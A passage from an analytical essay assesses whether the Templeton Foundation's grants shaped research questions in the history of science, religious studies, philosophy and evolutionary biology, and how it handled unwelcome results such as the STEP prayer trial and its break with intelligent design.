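These programmes received a small share of the foundation's total giving. The course awards, CTNS's programme grants, Larson's institute, the Duke centre, the forgiveness research and the seminary programme add up to about $66 million. That total overstates the foundation's spending on them, because the CTNS figure probably includes some of the course awards and other donors contributed to the forgiveness research. Even so, $66 million is less than the foundation was giving away each year by 2010, and under 3 per cent of what it had given by the end of 2025.

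A better test would compare spending on each topic with the growth of research on it. If Templeton's money drives growth, the topics that received the most should have grown fastest, and growth should slow where the money stops. There is no published breakdown of spending, so anyone running the test would first have to sort the grants of the foundation and its two sister bodies by subject, one at a time. Until someone does that, the available figures will mostly describe the programmes that grew, because those are the ones supporters have had reason to count.

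## Changed research questions in four disciplines

Publication counts can show that a subject grew, but not who chose its questions. Agenda capture is easier to judge within one discipline, by comparing research before and after the funding arrived. The Templeton Foundation has been suspected of it in the history of science, the academic study of religion, analytic philosophy and evolutionary biology. The case is weakest in history and strongest in biology, where the foundation wrote the questions itself.

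### History of science

Historians have spent decades correcting the conflict thesis, but Jordan argues in the 2024 article on Templeton's view of history that they usually give "a free pass" to stories in which science and religion always got along. According to Jordan, these stories serve partisans just as well as stories of warfare. Templeton believed in harmony and paid for much of the field, so his money may explain why historians treat the two kinds of story differently.

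Historians were already moving away from the conflict thesis before the foundation existed, which is evidence against the simplest version of that suspicion. But six of the nine works that Jordan lists as having helped to discredit the thesis date from 2000 to 2019, when Templeton was funding the field. The funding may have increased the number of such books, though a successful idea in a growing field would also have led to more of them.

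Historians also had good reasons of their own to keep criticizing the conflict thesis. Draper and White got a lot wrong, and the public went on believing them. One of the nine works, a 2018 collection, calls the thesis "the idea that wouldn't die". Scholars tend to correct the mistakes they hear most often, and in the 2000s the New Atheists were repeating this one to very large audiences. But this explains only part of their focus, because stories of harmony are also popular, especially in churches, and historians could have spent more time on those.

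Historians do criticise stories of harmony, though they seldom make them the main subject, so "a free pass" is also a little too strong. Brooke considers a history of permanent harmony as wrong as one of permanent conflict. Ronald Numbers's 2009 collection of myths about science and religion, another of the nine works, includes a chapter against the claim that Christianity gave birth to modern science. Hutchison and Brooke had both undermined the account of mechanical philosophy on which Templeton's own story depends.

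Funding could account for some of that neglect. By 1997 a historian looking for a grant could read in The Chronicle of Higher Education that the foundation thought scientific and religious viewpoints "can be integrated". A project on the errors of the conflict thesis would have looked more likely to win funding than one on the errors of harmony. The historian might never have proposed the second project, so the foundation would not have had to reject it. Jordan's article is a counterexample, since it criticises the founder's own story of harmony and Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for it. But it appeared sixteen years after Templeton died, so it is weak evidence of what applicants expected in the 1990s.

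The historical evidence is enough to explain why scholars rejected the conflict thesis. It is unclear whether money explains why they have said relatively little about harmony, and nobody has compared historians who took Templeton grants with those who did not. If both groups neglect stories of harmony equally, the cause is probably something other than the grants.

### The academic study of religion

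Donald Wiebe, a scholar of religion at the University of Toronto, believes that Templeton money brought theology back into the scientific study of religion after scholars had struggled to remove it. *Religious Biases in Funding Religious Studies Research?* (Wiebe 2009) examines two grants for the cognitive science of religion, which uses psychology and evolutionary theory to explain why people believe in gods and take part in rituals. Wiebe thinks a science of religion should look only for natural causes. This rule does not require scholars to deny that God exists, and he criticises the philosopher Daniel Dennett for mixing atheism with the science.

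One of the grants went to Queen's University Belfast, for a project meant to demonstrate that religious beliefs and practices bring "powerful selective advantages". Some junior researchers there were uneasy about the funding and talked to Wiebe, who later obtained the proposal. The applicants suggest that the evolution of cooperation may owe more than scientists realise to "the hand of God at work in the mind of man". They assure the foundation that the project "fits solidly within the Templeton donor's mandate", present it as an advantage that they are not theologians, and complain that science departments seldom pay for research on religion.

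The line about the hand of God can be read without assuming that God exists. People who think a god is watching them may cooperate more, in which case the idea of God affected evolution whether or not God exists. Wiebe rejects this reading because the applicants insist so firmly that they fit a religious mandate. He concludes that they either meant the theology or presented an ordinary project as religious to get the grant. He objects that the first confuses religion with science and the second is dishonest.

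But which explanation is true matters a great deal for agenda capture. If the applicants only changed how they described their project, the foundation affected the proposal but not the research. Wiebe had the proposal but no results, because the project had barely started. Comparing the proposal with the resulting papers would be a better test, and anyone could still do it.

The other grant paid for a project at Oxford called Cognition, Religion and Theology, run jointly by an anthropology centre and the Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion. The project explicitly included theology. When the organisers announced a small-grants competition in 2008, they mentioned a need for "enhancing the field's theological engagement". They invited proposals on whether the science was compatible with Christian doctrine and with arguments that fine-tuning in biology supports belief in God. Wiebe found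 this astounding, and wrote that no other science in a modern university would question its own basic assumptions in this way.

The grantees replied that explaining why people hold religious beliefs does not show that those beliefs are false. Justin Barrett, the psychologist who ran the project with the philosopher Roger Trigg, compared belief in God with a person's belief that their partner loves them. Even a complete evolutionary and neurological account of that belief would not show whether the partner does love them. In the same way, an atheist could use the science to explain why people persist in believing in a fictitious being, and a believer could take it as a sign that God designed people to know him, while both accepted every finding. Barrett and two other prominent researchers also criticised a draft of Wiebe's argument, and Wiebe thanked them for their "forceful criticism" but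 changed little.

Wiebe answers that if natural causes fully explain why people believe in gods, science gives no reason to think that gods exist. That is right, but Barrett can accept it, because he claims only that the science leaves the question open. Their real disagreement is over whether a scientific project should spend money on that question. Wiebe also overstates his case when he says that the Oxford project assumed cognitive science was compatible with intelligent design. The organisers asked applicants whether the science fitted certain arguments for God, and an applicant could have answered no.

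Wiebe notes that the Oxford anthropology centre running the Templeton-funded project was also running another, Explaining Religion, with money from the European Commission. The two projects shared space, administrators and researchers. Wiebe regretted the connection because he considered the European project "wholly free of religious and/or metaphysical concerns". But the overlap strengthens his case, because only the Templeton project included theology and the shared setting allows an unusually close comparison between the two funders.

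These two projects are fairly good evidence that the money added theological questions to the field's agenda, although two is a small number, and Barrett and Trigg were both theists who probably wanted to ask such questions anyway. There is no sign that the money pushed out scientific questions, which the centre was pursuing at the same time with public money.

Wiebe also predicted that the study of religion would lose what little respect it had in universities because of religious funding. He offered no evidence that this had begun, but he reported pressure that would make such evidence harder to find. He had heard "in no uncertain terms" that he should keep his concerns private, because publishing them could put future grants at risk. In a discipline with so few funders, other scholars with the same doubts may well have said nothing.

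### Analytic philosophy

Philosophers need little equipment, and their grants have usually been small. Nathan Schneider's 2012 article "The Templeton Effect", as summarised in Zhu's *The philosophy of Templeton*, reports that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, typically gave individual philosophers $25,000 to $50,000. The John Templeton Foundation meanwhile gave $4.4 million to Alfred Mele at Florida State University for work on free will, and $5 million to John Martin Fischer at the University of California, Riverside, for work on immortality. Fischer's grant was at least 100 times the usual NEH award. Daily Nous' *Future of Templeton Philosophy Funding Uncertain* roughly estimates that philosophers received $57 million from the foundation and $7 million from the NEH in the five years up to 2016.

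Schneider thought these grants followed "a certain apologetic logic", even when they went to philosophers who were not religious. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed a well-known reply to the problem of evil, which is that God allows evil because a world with free creatures is good enough to justify it. The reply fails if nobody has free will, and Mele is a respected opponent of neuroscientists who say that nobody does. Cosmology matters because some theists argue that God set the constants of physics to make life possible. The foundation paid for work on cosmology by Barry Loewer, who has little interest in that argument. Fischer does not believe in an afterlife, but Schneider suggested that spending $5 million on the subject might make other people's belief in it look more reasonable.

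This theory is hard to test, because almost any big question in metaphysics is useful to some argument about God, and philosophers with no religious interests had been writing about free will for centuries. Mele's own record is more informative. Zhu notes that Mele's earlier work showed little interest in religion, but his Templeton project had a part devoted to theology. This is only one scholar, but it suggests that his grant, like the Oxford grant, added a religious component to research that was already going on.

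Jason Stanley, then a philosopher at Rutgers, started a public argument by writing on Facebook that he would not accept Templeton money or speak at conferences the foundation paid for. He expected its grants to lead to a huge number of papers and books that took religious perspectives very seriously. Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, reposted the comment on his blog, where it drew more than a hundred replies. Several of the philosophers involved told Inside Higher Ed that the foundation was clearly not attaching ideological conditions to its grants. Stanley objected that only certain topics could attract so much money, and said this would worry him whoever the donor was. He was most concerned about young philosophers, who might feel they had to work on those topics and reach conclusions the donor would like.

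Peter Godfrey-Smith, of the City University of New York, agreed with him. He wrote that philosophers constantly have to decide which ideas deserve attention, and he thought the money was affecting those decisions because the side of an issue that touched on religion was better funded. Gordon Knight, of Iowa State University, replied that theists were a minority of about 20 per cent in the profession and that supporting a minority broadens the debate. Tim Maudlin, of New York University, said that the foundation had supported good work on theoretical physics that had struggled to find money elsewhere, but he too would have preferred many foundations to pay for it.

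Neither Knight nor Maudlin denies that the grants affected what philosophers worked on. Knight's argument depends on the grants giving theism more of a hearing, and Maudlin's depends on their supporting some research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Both thought these changes were for the better. Maudlin's example is also some evidence against Schneider's theory, because much of the philosophy of physics has no obvious use in defending religion.

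The foundation was a major funder of Cambridge University's celebration of Darwin's bicentenary in 2009. In comments published by Daily Nous, Dennett said it required the organisers to schedule several workshops on Darwin and religion, and that a theologian spoke at one of them on "evolutionary Christology". He said other events also had to include theologians, and that he stopped taking the money after attending several and noticing how embarrassed the theologians were. If he is right, the foundation went beyond offering an incentive and decided part of the programme of a scientific anniversary. Some Daily Nous readers saw nothing wrong with a funder paying for the subject it cares about, and one thought Cambridge deserved more of the blame for not covering the costs itself.

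By 2023 Dennett thought the foundation's policies had improved, and he gave some of the credit to critics like himself. An anonymous commenter who had dealt with the foundation for many years credited the academics it had hired during the 2010s. Evidence from 2009 may therefore be a poor guide to how the foundation behaved later.

In July 2023 news broke that the foundation had closed its Philosophy and Theology department. A new area called Religion, Science, and Society took over its work and that of two other departments. The new area's description put more weight on how religious beliefs and practices affect human flourishing, and on research that engages with the sciences. An unnamed source told Daily Nous that the department's director and administrative staff had lost their jobs, and an anonymous commenter predicted "really bad news for philosophy". The foundation said that it still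 had people with experience of philosophy grants, that existing grants were safe, and that it would keep supporting philosophers through interdisciplinary projects.

The foundation has continued to fund philosophers since then, at least when they work with scientists. In 2025 it gave about $600,000 to a team studying DNA under Stefan Linquist, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, and in 2026 it helped to pay for a new research consortium under another philosopher, Alan Love. Nobody seems to have worked out whether its total funding for philosophy has fallen. If it has, that would allow a useful test. Work on immortality, for instance, should decline relative to topics the foundation never favoured as the old grants run out. If that work doesn't decline, either the grants mattered less than both sides assumed or they created an interest that could survive without them.

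Even at its height, the foundation paid for only a small part of American philosophy. Its $57 million over five years comes to $11.4 million a year, enough for perhaps a hundred salaries in a profession of several thousand people. Universities pay most philosophers to teach and let them choose their own research. But money for conferences, postdoctoral jobs and time away from teaching is much scarcer, and the foundation was a dominant source of it. Stanley was probably right to worry about young philosophers in particular, since these are the things they most need.

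### Evolutionary biology

In its 2020 call for proposals, the *Science of Purpose Funding Initiative*, the John Templeton Foundation asked biologists, "Is it time to resuscitate purposiveness in biology?" The foundation backed the call with more than $20 million over five years. The call lists nine themes, including agency, development and macroevolution, each with sample questions. Applicants could propose a different topic if it related to goal-directed outcomes in nature. Scientists, philosophers and foundation staff reviewed the proposals, with special emphasis on young scholars.

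Most of that money went to one programme, "Agency, Directionality, and Function: Foundations for a Science of Purpose", which Alan Love, a philosopher of biology at the University of Minnesota, led from 2021 to 2024. An interview by Barksdale, *Is One of Biology’s Perennial Themes Ready for a Fresh Look?*, gives the budget as $14.5 million for 24 projects involving more than 75 people. That is about $600,000 per project, less the cost of coordination. The foundation also influenced how the participants worked. According to the University of Minnesota's *Research on Purpose*, the foundation wanted teams of philosophers and scientists to keep meeting and influencing one another for three years, instead of working separately on their own grants.

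Purpose is an awkward subject for biologists. They say that teeth are for chewing, although evolution has no foresight. Love and Dresow (2022), in *Organizing Interdisciplinary Research on Purpose*, use the example of the star-nosed mole, whose snout has 22 fleshy tendrils that help it handle tiny prey quickly. But a feature's present use is not always the reason it evolved. Many biologists think Darwin made talk of purpose obsolete, yet they still rely on related words such as "function". Love and Dresow wanted philosophers to make these ideas more precise, and then modellers and experimenters to find ways of measuring them.

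Some of the projects were fairly conventional science. Benjamin Allen, a mathematical biologist, built models of how natural selection can produce cooperation that looks purposeful. Ryan Adams, a computer scientist at Princeton, worked on simulations of groups that pursue a goal together, as hunting wolves do. Philip Donoghue, a palaeobiologist at Bristol, studied the more speculative question of whether the Earth's major chemical cycles have evolved in a particular direction.

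The programme's most controversial idea is biological agency. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined it as the capacity of a living system to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. By this definition, a bacterium and an oak tree both have agency, although neither has a mind. Sultan and her colleagues argued that agency could fill gaps in gene-focused explanations, such as how new traits originate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), some supporters go further and regard agency as a fundamental attribute of all life.

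In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco, of the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Richard Gawne argue that biologists have no use for the idea that all organisms pursue goals. When a bacterium swims towards food, they say, its "goal" might just mean that natural selection favoured bacteria that did so. Biologists already call this adaptation and have a well-tested theory of it. Or it might mean that the bacterium has a goal in the way a person does, but bacteria cannot form a mental picture of what they want and report it, as people can. DiFrisco and Gawne see no further kind of goal, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, that would need its own theory.

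They also doubt that anyone could find out what an organism's goals are. Some supporters define a goal as a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and return to after a disturbance. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that, by this definition, every animal's goal is to die. Looking for what is good for the organism doesn't help either. Male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that their bodies break down and they die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. The mating looks self-destructive to a human observer, and a biologist can only tell whether it is adaptive by counting offspring, which means relying on natural selection for the explanation.

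DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the claim that the whole organism controls its parts. Experimenters identify causes by changing one thing and seeing whether something else changes. They can delete a gene from a yeast cell or raise the cell's temperature, but they cannot alter the whole cell while leaving all its parts as they were, so no experiment can separate the influence of the whole from that of the parts. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that larger things can affect smaller ones. In a nerve cell, the voltage across the membrane opens and closes tiny protein channels, and the channels in turn change the voltage. But physiologists worked this out by ordinary experiments, without any theory of agency.

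Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that the critics had misunderstood her. She said there was nothing "spooky" about agency. In her usage, it results from physical processes and involves no conscious desire. She regards its existence as a hypothesis that biologists can test.

The science writer Philip Ball gives a fuller defence in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He argues that DiFrisco and Gawne treat agency as a rival explanation when it is something to be explained. Photosynthesis, he says, is also nothing more than a series of molecular events, but nobody thinks biologists should stop using the word. His main example is a hare running from a fox. Natural selection explains why hares run from foxes in general, but it does not predict when a particular hare will turn, or whether it will run or hide. That depends on how the hare combines information about the terrain, its own tiredness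 and the distance to the fox. Bacteria also respond to several signals at once, in a much simpler way. Ball thinks a theory of agency could describe what such cases have in common. He is not a neutral judge, because the John Templeton Foundation (2023) published his review of the subject, but his argument does not depend on who paid him.

Ball concedes, however, that agency arises from mechanisms and natural selection, that some of its supporters have claimed too much, and that it is fair to ask how anyone can identify a goal an organism never reaches. DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the bolder view that agency explains things mechanisms and natural selection cannot, and they set aside several milder definitions. Their case against the bolder view is stronger than Ball's defense. Their criticism does not refute the milder view that "agency" is a useful name for a group of related abilities,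 but its usefulness has yet to be shown.

Love proposed a reasonable standard when he told Barksdale that the metaphors that have mattered in science led scientists to do new things, such as collecting different kinds of data. By that standard, the results so far are modest. Quanta Magazine, though sympathetic to the idea, concluded in July 2026 that there was still no proper theory of agency that could support a research programme. The philosopher Samir Okasha told the magazine that "agency" is often just "a fancy synonym" for organisms' ability to respond flexibly, which biologists have always known about. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) argues that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than mechanistic ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

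The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne makes a harsher charge in *The John Templeton Foundation is at it again* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024). He argues that the foundation funds research into biological purpose because it hopes that people who lose confidence in standard evolutionary theory will see the hand of God instead. He may be right about the foundation's hopes, given what its founder believed, but the charge poorly describes projects such as Allen's, which explains apparent purpose by natural selection. A former senior vice president of the foundation, commenting on Daily Nous, said that the programme investigates whether ideas about purpose help biologists form hypotheses and explanations, and has nothing to do with "divine tinkering".

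The programme also funded people who doubted its central idea. Love said that some participants explicitly disagreed with one another. Another commenter on Daily Nous, a philosopher taking part in the programme's events, named DiFrisco as the leader of one of its projects. If so, the foundation supported a co-author of the most thorough critique of the idea of biological agency, though DiFrisco credits the Crick Institute with funding that paper. In it, DiFrisco and Gawne also suggest why agency appeals to people, citing psychological research on the human habit of seeing intentions where there are none. One of the researchers they cite is Barrett, whose Oxford project Wiebe had accused of protecting religion from science.

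The foundation is still open to the charge of agenda capture, because it picked the subject, wrote sample questions and offered the money before any applicant had replied. According to Coyne's post, its later call for proposals listed the science of purpose first and especially encouraged researchers who already knew the foundation's work in the area. The $14.5 million was small by the standards of biology, but theoretical and philosophical work on evolution gets much less funding, so the money could change what many people in that field worked on for three years.

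It is harder to say how much they changed their research rather than their descriptions of it. Linquist's 2025 project is about transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves and move around the genome. The team includes prominent defenders of the view that most human DNA is junk, which fits poorly with the idea of purpose in nature. But the grant summary calls transposons "ecological agents". The biochemist Larry Moran, in Sandwalk's *Templeton Foundation funds a grant on transposons* (2025), calls "agent" and "agency" buzzwords and is "pretty sure" the applicants knew why Templeton would like them. He is guessing at their motives, and "agent" is not much of a stretch, since biologists have described transposons as selfish for about 45 years. If he is right, though, the foundation's money changed the research less than it seems to have. Wiebe had the same problem with the Belfast proposal.

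Interest in purpose also predated the call. Walsh had published a book on organisms and agency in 2015, and eminent biologists such as Jacques Monod had been saying for decades that living things behave as if they had goals. The foundation had encouraged some of the more recent interest. In 2016 it gave about $8 million to research on the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a proposal to broaden standard evolutionary theory, and DiFrisco and Gawne see much of the writing on agency as an extension of that work. So the debate would probably have continued without the 2020 call, but with fewer people and fewer experiments.

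A separate team has been studying the programme's effect on its participants, which is very unusual. James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, told UC Davis that the team wants to see whether researchers "think differently" about agency, directionality and function after three years on the grant. That would show whether the grant changed anyone's mind, but not what the same people would have studied without it.

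The foundation has continued to fund this research, giving $4.2 million to a team led by the University of Rochester to study how living things generate and pursue goals. Love now leads a successor to the original programme, a consortium with $8 million to spend between April 2026 and March 2031, according to the University of Minnesota's *Announcing the Consortium for Advancing a Science of Purpose*. The foundation and private donors are funding it together. It would be a better sign if the agencies that fund most biology also began to support this work, because they have no particular attachment to purpose and would have to be persuaded by the results.

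## Results and grantees that went against the funder

A funder that picks a field's questions may still leave researchers free to answer them. This freedom is easier to judge from how the funder treats results it dislikes than from results it likes. Honest and meddling funders would both be glad to see favorable results published, but a funder that interferes with researchers' answers has a reason to delay or bury unwelcome ones, or to stop funding the people who produced them.

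Judging a funder by the known cases that went against it tends to favor the funder, because nobody would know to count a result it had buried completely. For the Templeton Foundation, the two best-documented cases are a large trial of prayer, which found no benefit, and intelligent design, a movement whose authors the foundation helped to fund and whose science it later rejected.

### The prayer trial

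In 1988 Randolph Byrd, a cardiologist in San Francisco, reported that heart patients did better when born-again Christians prayed for them. Byrd compared 26 outcomes and found an advantage on six. With that many comparisons, one or two will usually look significant by chance, and the outcomes overlapped, since a patient who needs one treatment often needs another. In 1997 Herbert Benson, a Harvard cardiologist known for his books on relaxation and healing, proposed a much larger and stricter trial.

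Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) enrolled 1,802 patients awaiting heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals for the *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*. Each patient opened a sealed envelope assigning them at random to one of three groups. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was any complication within 30 days of surgery.

| | Told "may or may not"; strangers prayed | Told "may or may not"; no study prayers | Told "will"; strangers prayed |
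|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 604 | 597 | 601 |
| Complication rate the researchers hoped for or expected | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Actual complication rate | 52% | 51% | 59% |
| Major events, such as a heart attack or stroke | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 16 | 14 | 13 |

Three Christian groups prayed for each patient for 14 days, starting the night before the operation, and knew only the patient's first name and an initial. Two were Catholic communities. The third was Silent Unity, the prayer ministry of the Unity movement, whose teaching on healing through prayer Templeton had learned as a child. The researchers said they could find no other groups able to handle a daily list for years, so the choice need not have come from the foundation, but it meant the trial tested Templeton's own tradition.

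The paper credits the John Templeton Foundation with supporting the study and a hospital company with supporting the Memphis site, but doesn't state the cost. Carey (2006), in *Long-Awaited Medical Study Questions the Power of Prayer*, put the total at $2.4 million, most of it from the foundation, while the foundation says it contributed $2.4 million itself.

Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, the prayers made no difference to the complication rate. At least 95 per cent of patients in every group expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them, so the trial measured only the effect of extra prayers from strangers. It was also too small to detect a reduction much smaller than ten percentage points.

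The 59 per cent figure was more awkward. Strangers prayed for both the first and third groups, so the difference between them must come from knowing about the prayers or from chance. The researchers had hoped this knowledge would help, but the complication rate was almost double what they had hoped for. At the first group's rate, about 39 fewer patients in the third group would have had a complication. A believer can explain a null result by saying that God does not submit to experiments, but that does not explain harm caused by a patient's own anxiety. The foundation was also paying medical schools to bring spirituality into patient care, and this result hinted that one way of doing so might hurt people.

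One of the researchers, Charles Bethea, suggested that patients may have wondered if they were so ill that the hospital had called in a prayer team. Harvard Gazette (2006) quotes another, Jeffery Dusek, as saying the team found raised adrenalin in the blood of patients who knew about the prayers. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the p-value for the difference was exactly 0.025, the threshold Benson and colleagues had set. They had made it stricter than usual because they were making two main comparisons.

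The interim figures strengthen the case that the difference between the groups arose by chance. When an independent safety board looked at the first half of the data, the complication rates were 63 per cent in the third group and 51 per cent in the first. Subtracting those patients from the final totals gives rates of about 55 and 54 per cent for the remaining patients. Unless the researchers later revised the early figures, almost all of the gap came from the first half of the trial.

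There is some sign that the researchers played down bad news. Among patients who did not know whether they were being prayed for, 18 per cent of those who received prayers had major events, against 13 per cent of those who did not, yet the abstract calls the rates "similar across the 3 groups". In the text, the researchers say that this difference may be due to chance, as may the 59 per cent complication rate among patients who knew they were being prayed for. *Hold the Prayers* (Silk, 2006) describes an editorial in the same journal whose writers asked whether the researchers would have been so quick to mention chance if prayer had seemed to help. The editorial's lead author, Mitchell Krucoff, worked at the foundation-funded Duke centre for spirituality and health, so this criticism of the researchers came from within the foundation's own network.

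### Five years from the last patient to publication

The trial enrolled its last patient in November 2000. In *Is Prayer Clinically Effective*, the psychologist David Myers expected the results in 2002. He was a trustee of the foundation at the time but had no part in the decision to fund the trial. The results did not appear online until 30 March 2006.

In October 2004, *Can Prayers Heal?* (Carey, 2004) covered the delay and quoted Richard Sloan, a Columbia professor and critic of prayer research, on Benson's silence: "He's got nothing, or we would have seen it by now." Sloan was right about the result. Benson said that at least two medical journals had asked for revisions and then rejected the paper, and that another was considering it. The American Heart Journal received the manuscript in January 2005, so the journal that had it in October probably rejected it too. The American Heart Journal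 accepted the paper that May and published it almost eleven months later.

Medical journals therefore account for much of the delay, and nothing in this timeline suggests that the foundation caused it. The period from 2001 to 2003 is harder to reconstruct. Researchers are often slow to write up null results even without pressure from a funder, and Benson had spent years promoting the health benefits of belief.

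This trial would also have been hard to suppress, because it involved six hospitals and newspapers had been writing about it since the 1990s. Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues (2002) had published the full design in *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* four years before the results came out. If the findings had never appeared, people would have drawn the same conclusion as Sloan. The foundation deserves some credit for paying for a trial with these safeguards, but the publication of the results is weaker evidence of its character than it would be if suppression had been easy.

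### How the foundation responded

The foundation put the study on its own website. A blog post from the time, *Scientific Methodology vs. Prayer*, quotes the foundation's statement that the "methodologically rigorous" trial had failed to confirm Byrd's finding. The foundation added that prayer research might continue in other forms. The blogger saw this as a hedge, which it was, but the foundation had still acknowledged the negative result.

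Silk saw the foundation's openness as a sign that it had matured. In the 1990s, he writes, a Templeton grant to David Larson's health institute had included $20,000 to place articles about the benefits of religion in magazines, at $2,000 per article. Such payments affect only which findings the public hears about, not the research itself. A funder that made them could accept unwelcome results from its grantees and still give readers a lopsided picture.

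Two people close to the foundation publicly accepted the null result, and neither appears to have been punished for it. Harold Koenig, who directed the Duke centre, told the Los Angeles Times in *Largest Study of Prayer to Date Finds It Has No Power* that researchers should "move on now" and spend the money elsewhere. The foundation later paid his centre to survey medical school deans. David Myers suggested in *Arm Twisting With the Almighty* that the trial might end such experiments. He published the article in *Science & Theology News*, a Templeton-backed newspaper, and Type Investigations still listed him as a foundation trustee in 2010.

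Myers had predicted the result. In 1997, after hearing about the trial from Benson and foundation staff, he filed a notarised statement saying that the prayers would have no measurable effect. He argued that the experiment treated God as a "celestial vending machine", that patients' families would already be praying, and that scripture warns against putting God to the test. He recorded this in advance so that nobody could later accuse him of making excuses.

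An article now on the foundation's website makes much the same arguments, including the vending machine. It is evidently by Frank Fincham, a psychologist at Florida State University whose research on prayer the foundation has funded. The article calls research on distant prayer possibly "ill advised" and says people could have foreseen that it would settle little. It also wrongly gives 52 per cent as the complication rate for patients who received no prayers. That was the rate for patients who received prayers without knowing it, so readers cannot tell from the article that the worse result came from comparing two groups that both received prayers.

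The philosopher Stephen Law (2017), in *Templeton announce new prayer study. But what about their old one?*, objects that the foundation called prayer studies a "dead end" only after one of them had failed. He thinks it would have celebrated a positive result. He is probably right, and the foundation can't easily reply that the objections to such studies were new, since one of its trustees had written them down before the trial. But Law also calls the study good science and says the foundation deserves credit for it. The foundation passed a harder test than a sponsor with no preference would have, because it published the opposite of the answer it had hoped for.

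### Prayer research after 2006

The Templeton philanthropies kept funding research on prayer, but mostly shifted to questions that don't depend on whether prayer cures anyone. In 2011 the Social Science Research Council in New York announced a foundation-funded programme on practices of prayer (SSRC (2011), *New directions in the study of prayer*). It chose 28 grantees the next year (Cox (2012), *NDSP grantees announced*). The organisers wanted scholars to study prayer as a social practice and to move beyond the "relatively narrow range of questions" that had dominated the subject (SSRC (2013)).

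Fincham studies how praying affects the person who prays, which can be tested whether or not God intervenes. In one experiment, he and his colleagues randomly assigned people to pray for their romantic partner, pray as usual, think positive thoughts about their partner or think about their day. After four weeks, those who had prayed for their partner reported fewer acts of infidelity.

A result that pleases the funder is also much more likely on these questions. A grant description on the John Templeton Foundation website, for six studies of prayer for a partner, promises "hard" evidence that even sceptical scientists would struggle to refute. It also mentions the chance of supporting Sir John's prediction that more spiritual citizens would need less healthcare. A researcher who writes this has told the funder which answer to expect before the work starts, though without falsifying anything.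 The foundation's sister bodies have funded similar work. Templeton Religion Trust gave $987,058 to *Prayer Vision: How Spiritual Practices Determine the World You See*, a project at Indiana University that ran from 2013 to 2016. Templeton World Charity Foundation has backed a project whose researchers hope to see contemplative prayer recognised as a clinical treatment.

Some research on healing other people through prayer also continued. By 2007 the foundation was paying $2.3 million for the Flame of Love Project, which studied "Godly love", mainly among Pentecostals. The project passed $150,000 to Candy Gunther Brown, a religion scholar at Indiana University, according to Political Research Associates' *Big Questions About Templeton* (2015), a hostile but detailed article from a group that monitors the political right. Brown, Mory and colleagues used this and other money to test the hearing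 or sight of 24 people in rural Mozambique before and after evangelists prayed over them in person. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Proximal Intercessory Prayer (STEPP)* reported significant improvements in both.

The study had no control group and no blinding, and it recruited mainly at revival meetings, where people had good reason to want to show that they were better. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, called it a perfect example of how not to design an experiment. Brown reasonably pointed out that people who pray for healing usually do so face to face, which Benson's trial had not tested, but she could have tested this with a control group. The foundation had seen this problem in an earlier trial it funded, on 40 arthritis patients. Patients who received hands-on prayer improved a good deal compared with those who received no treatment, while added prayers from a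 distance had no significant effect.

A few years after its most rigorous prayer study found no benefit from prayer, the foundation's money helped pay for a far weaker study that reported large effects. The directors of the Flame of Love Project may have chosen Brown's study without consulting the foundation, and the $150,000 involved was a sixteenth of what Benson's trial cost. Still, if the foundation had fully learned the lesson of that trial, it would have insisted on better methods from anyone making the same kind of claim.

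### Intelligent design

Supporters of intelligent design hold that some features of life or the universe are best explained by a designer. The movement's main base is the Discovery Institute in Seattle. In the 1990s Templeton money went to book projects by two of its theorists, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez. Type Investigations describes both men as affiliated with the institute when they received the money. According to other accounts, organisations that the foundation supported made the awards, and the two men joined the institute afterwards. If so, the foundation may have known little about what it was backing.

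By the time of these grants, the foundation had also begun to support a programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science that opposed creationism, according to Type Investigations. The later break was therefore a smaller change of position than it can seem.

The break became public in the mid-2000s. In 2005 a federal court in Pennsylvania heard *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, a case about a school board that wanted pupils told about intelligent design, and some news outlets described the foundation as a supporter of the movement. The foundation denied it. Charles Harper, by then a senior vice president, told The New York Times that intelligent-design people "don't come out very well in our world of scientific review". In 2007 another official wrote to the Los Angeles Times that the foundation did not consider the movement's science sound. By 2011 the foundation was warning intelligent-design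 researchers not to apply.

The foundation also funded efforts to persuade Christians to accept evolution. One recipient was BioLogos, which the geneticist Francis Collins headed until President Obama chose him to run the National Institutes of Health. BioLogos argues that God created life through evolution, so evangelicals do not have to choose between their faith and biology.

Harper's remark suggests that the foundation learned from evidence, because reviewers looked at the proposals and found them weak. But the timing suggests concern for its reputation, since it made its clearest public statements when journalists were linking it to a movement that most scientists despised. The two motives are hard to separate because the foundation wanted scientists' respect, and dropping ideas that scientists have refuted is one way to keep it. Concern for its reputation probably explains why it spoke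 out when it did, though what it said may well have come from the scientific review. The dates of its last grants to the movement's supporters would help, because if it had stopped funding them well before 2005, the press can't have been the reason.

Reputation was probably not the foundation's only concern, since it could have protected that by quietly ending the grants. It also paid for pro-evolution work among evangelicals, which risked annoying religious allies, and Jack Templeton was an evangelical himself. The foundation did not shun everyone sympathetic to intelligent design, either. In 2010 it supported a conference to mark the retirement of Alvin Plantinga, who had at times been an ally of the movement and later won the Templeton Prize.

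But rejecting intelligent design conflicted little with Templeton's theology. He believed in a God who is always at work in nature, which fits the message of BioLogos better than an argument that looks for God where evolution supposedly fails. The prayer trial is the better test because its result went against something his own religious tradition taught.

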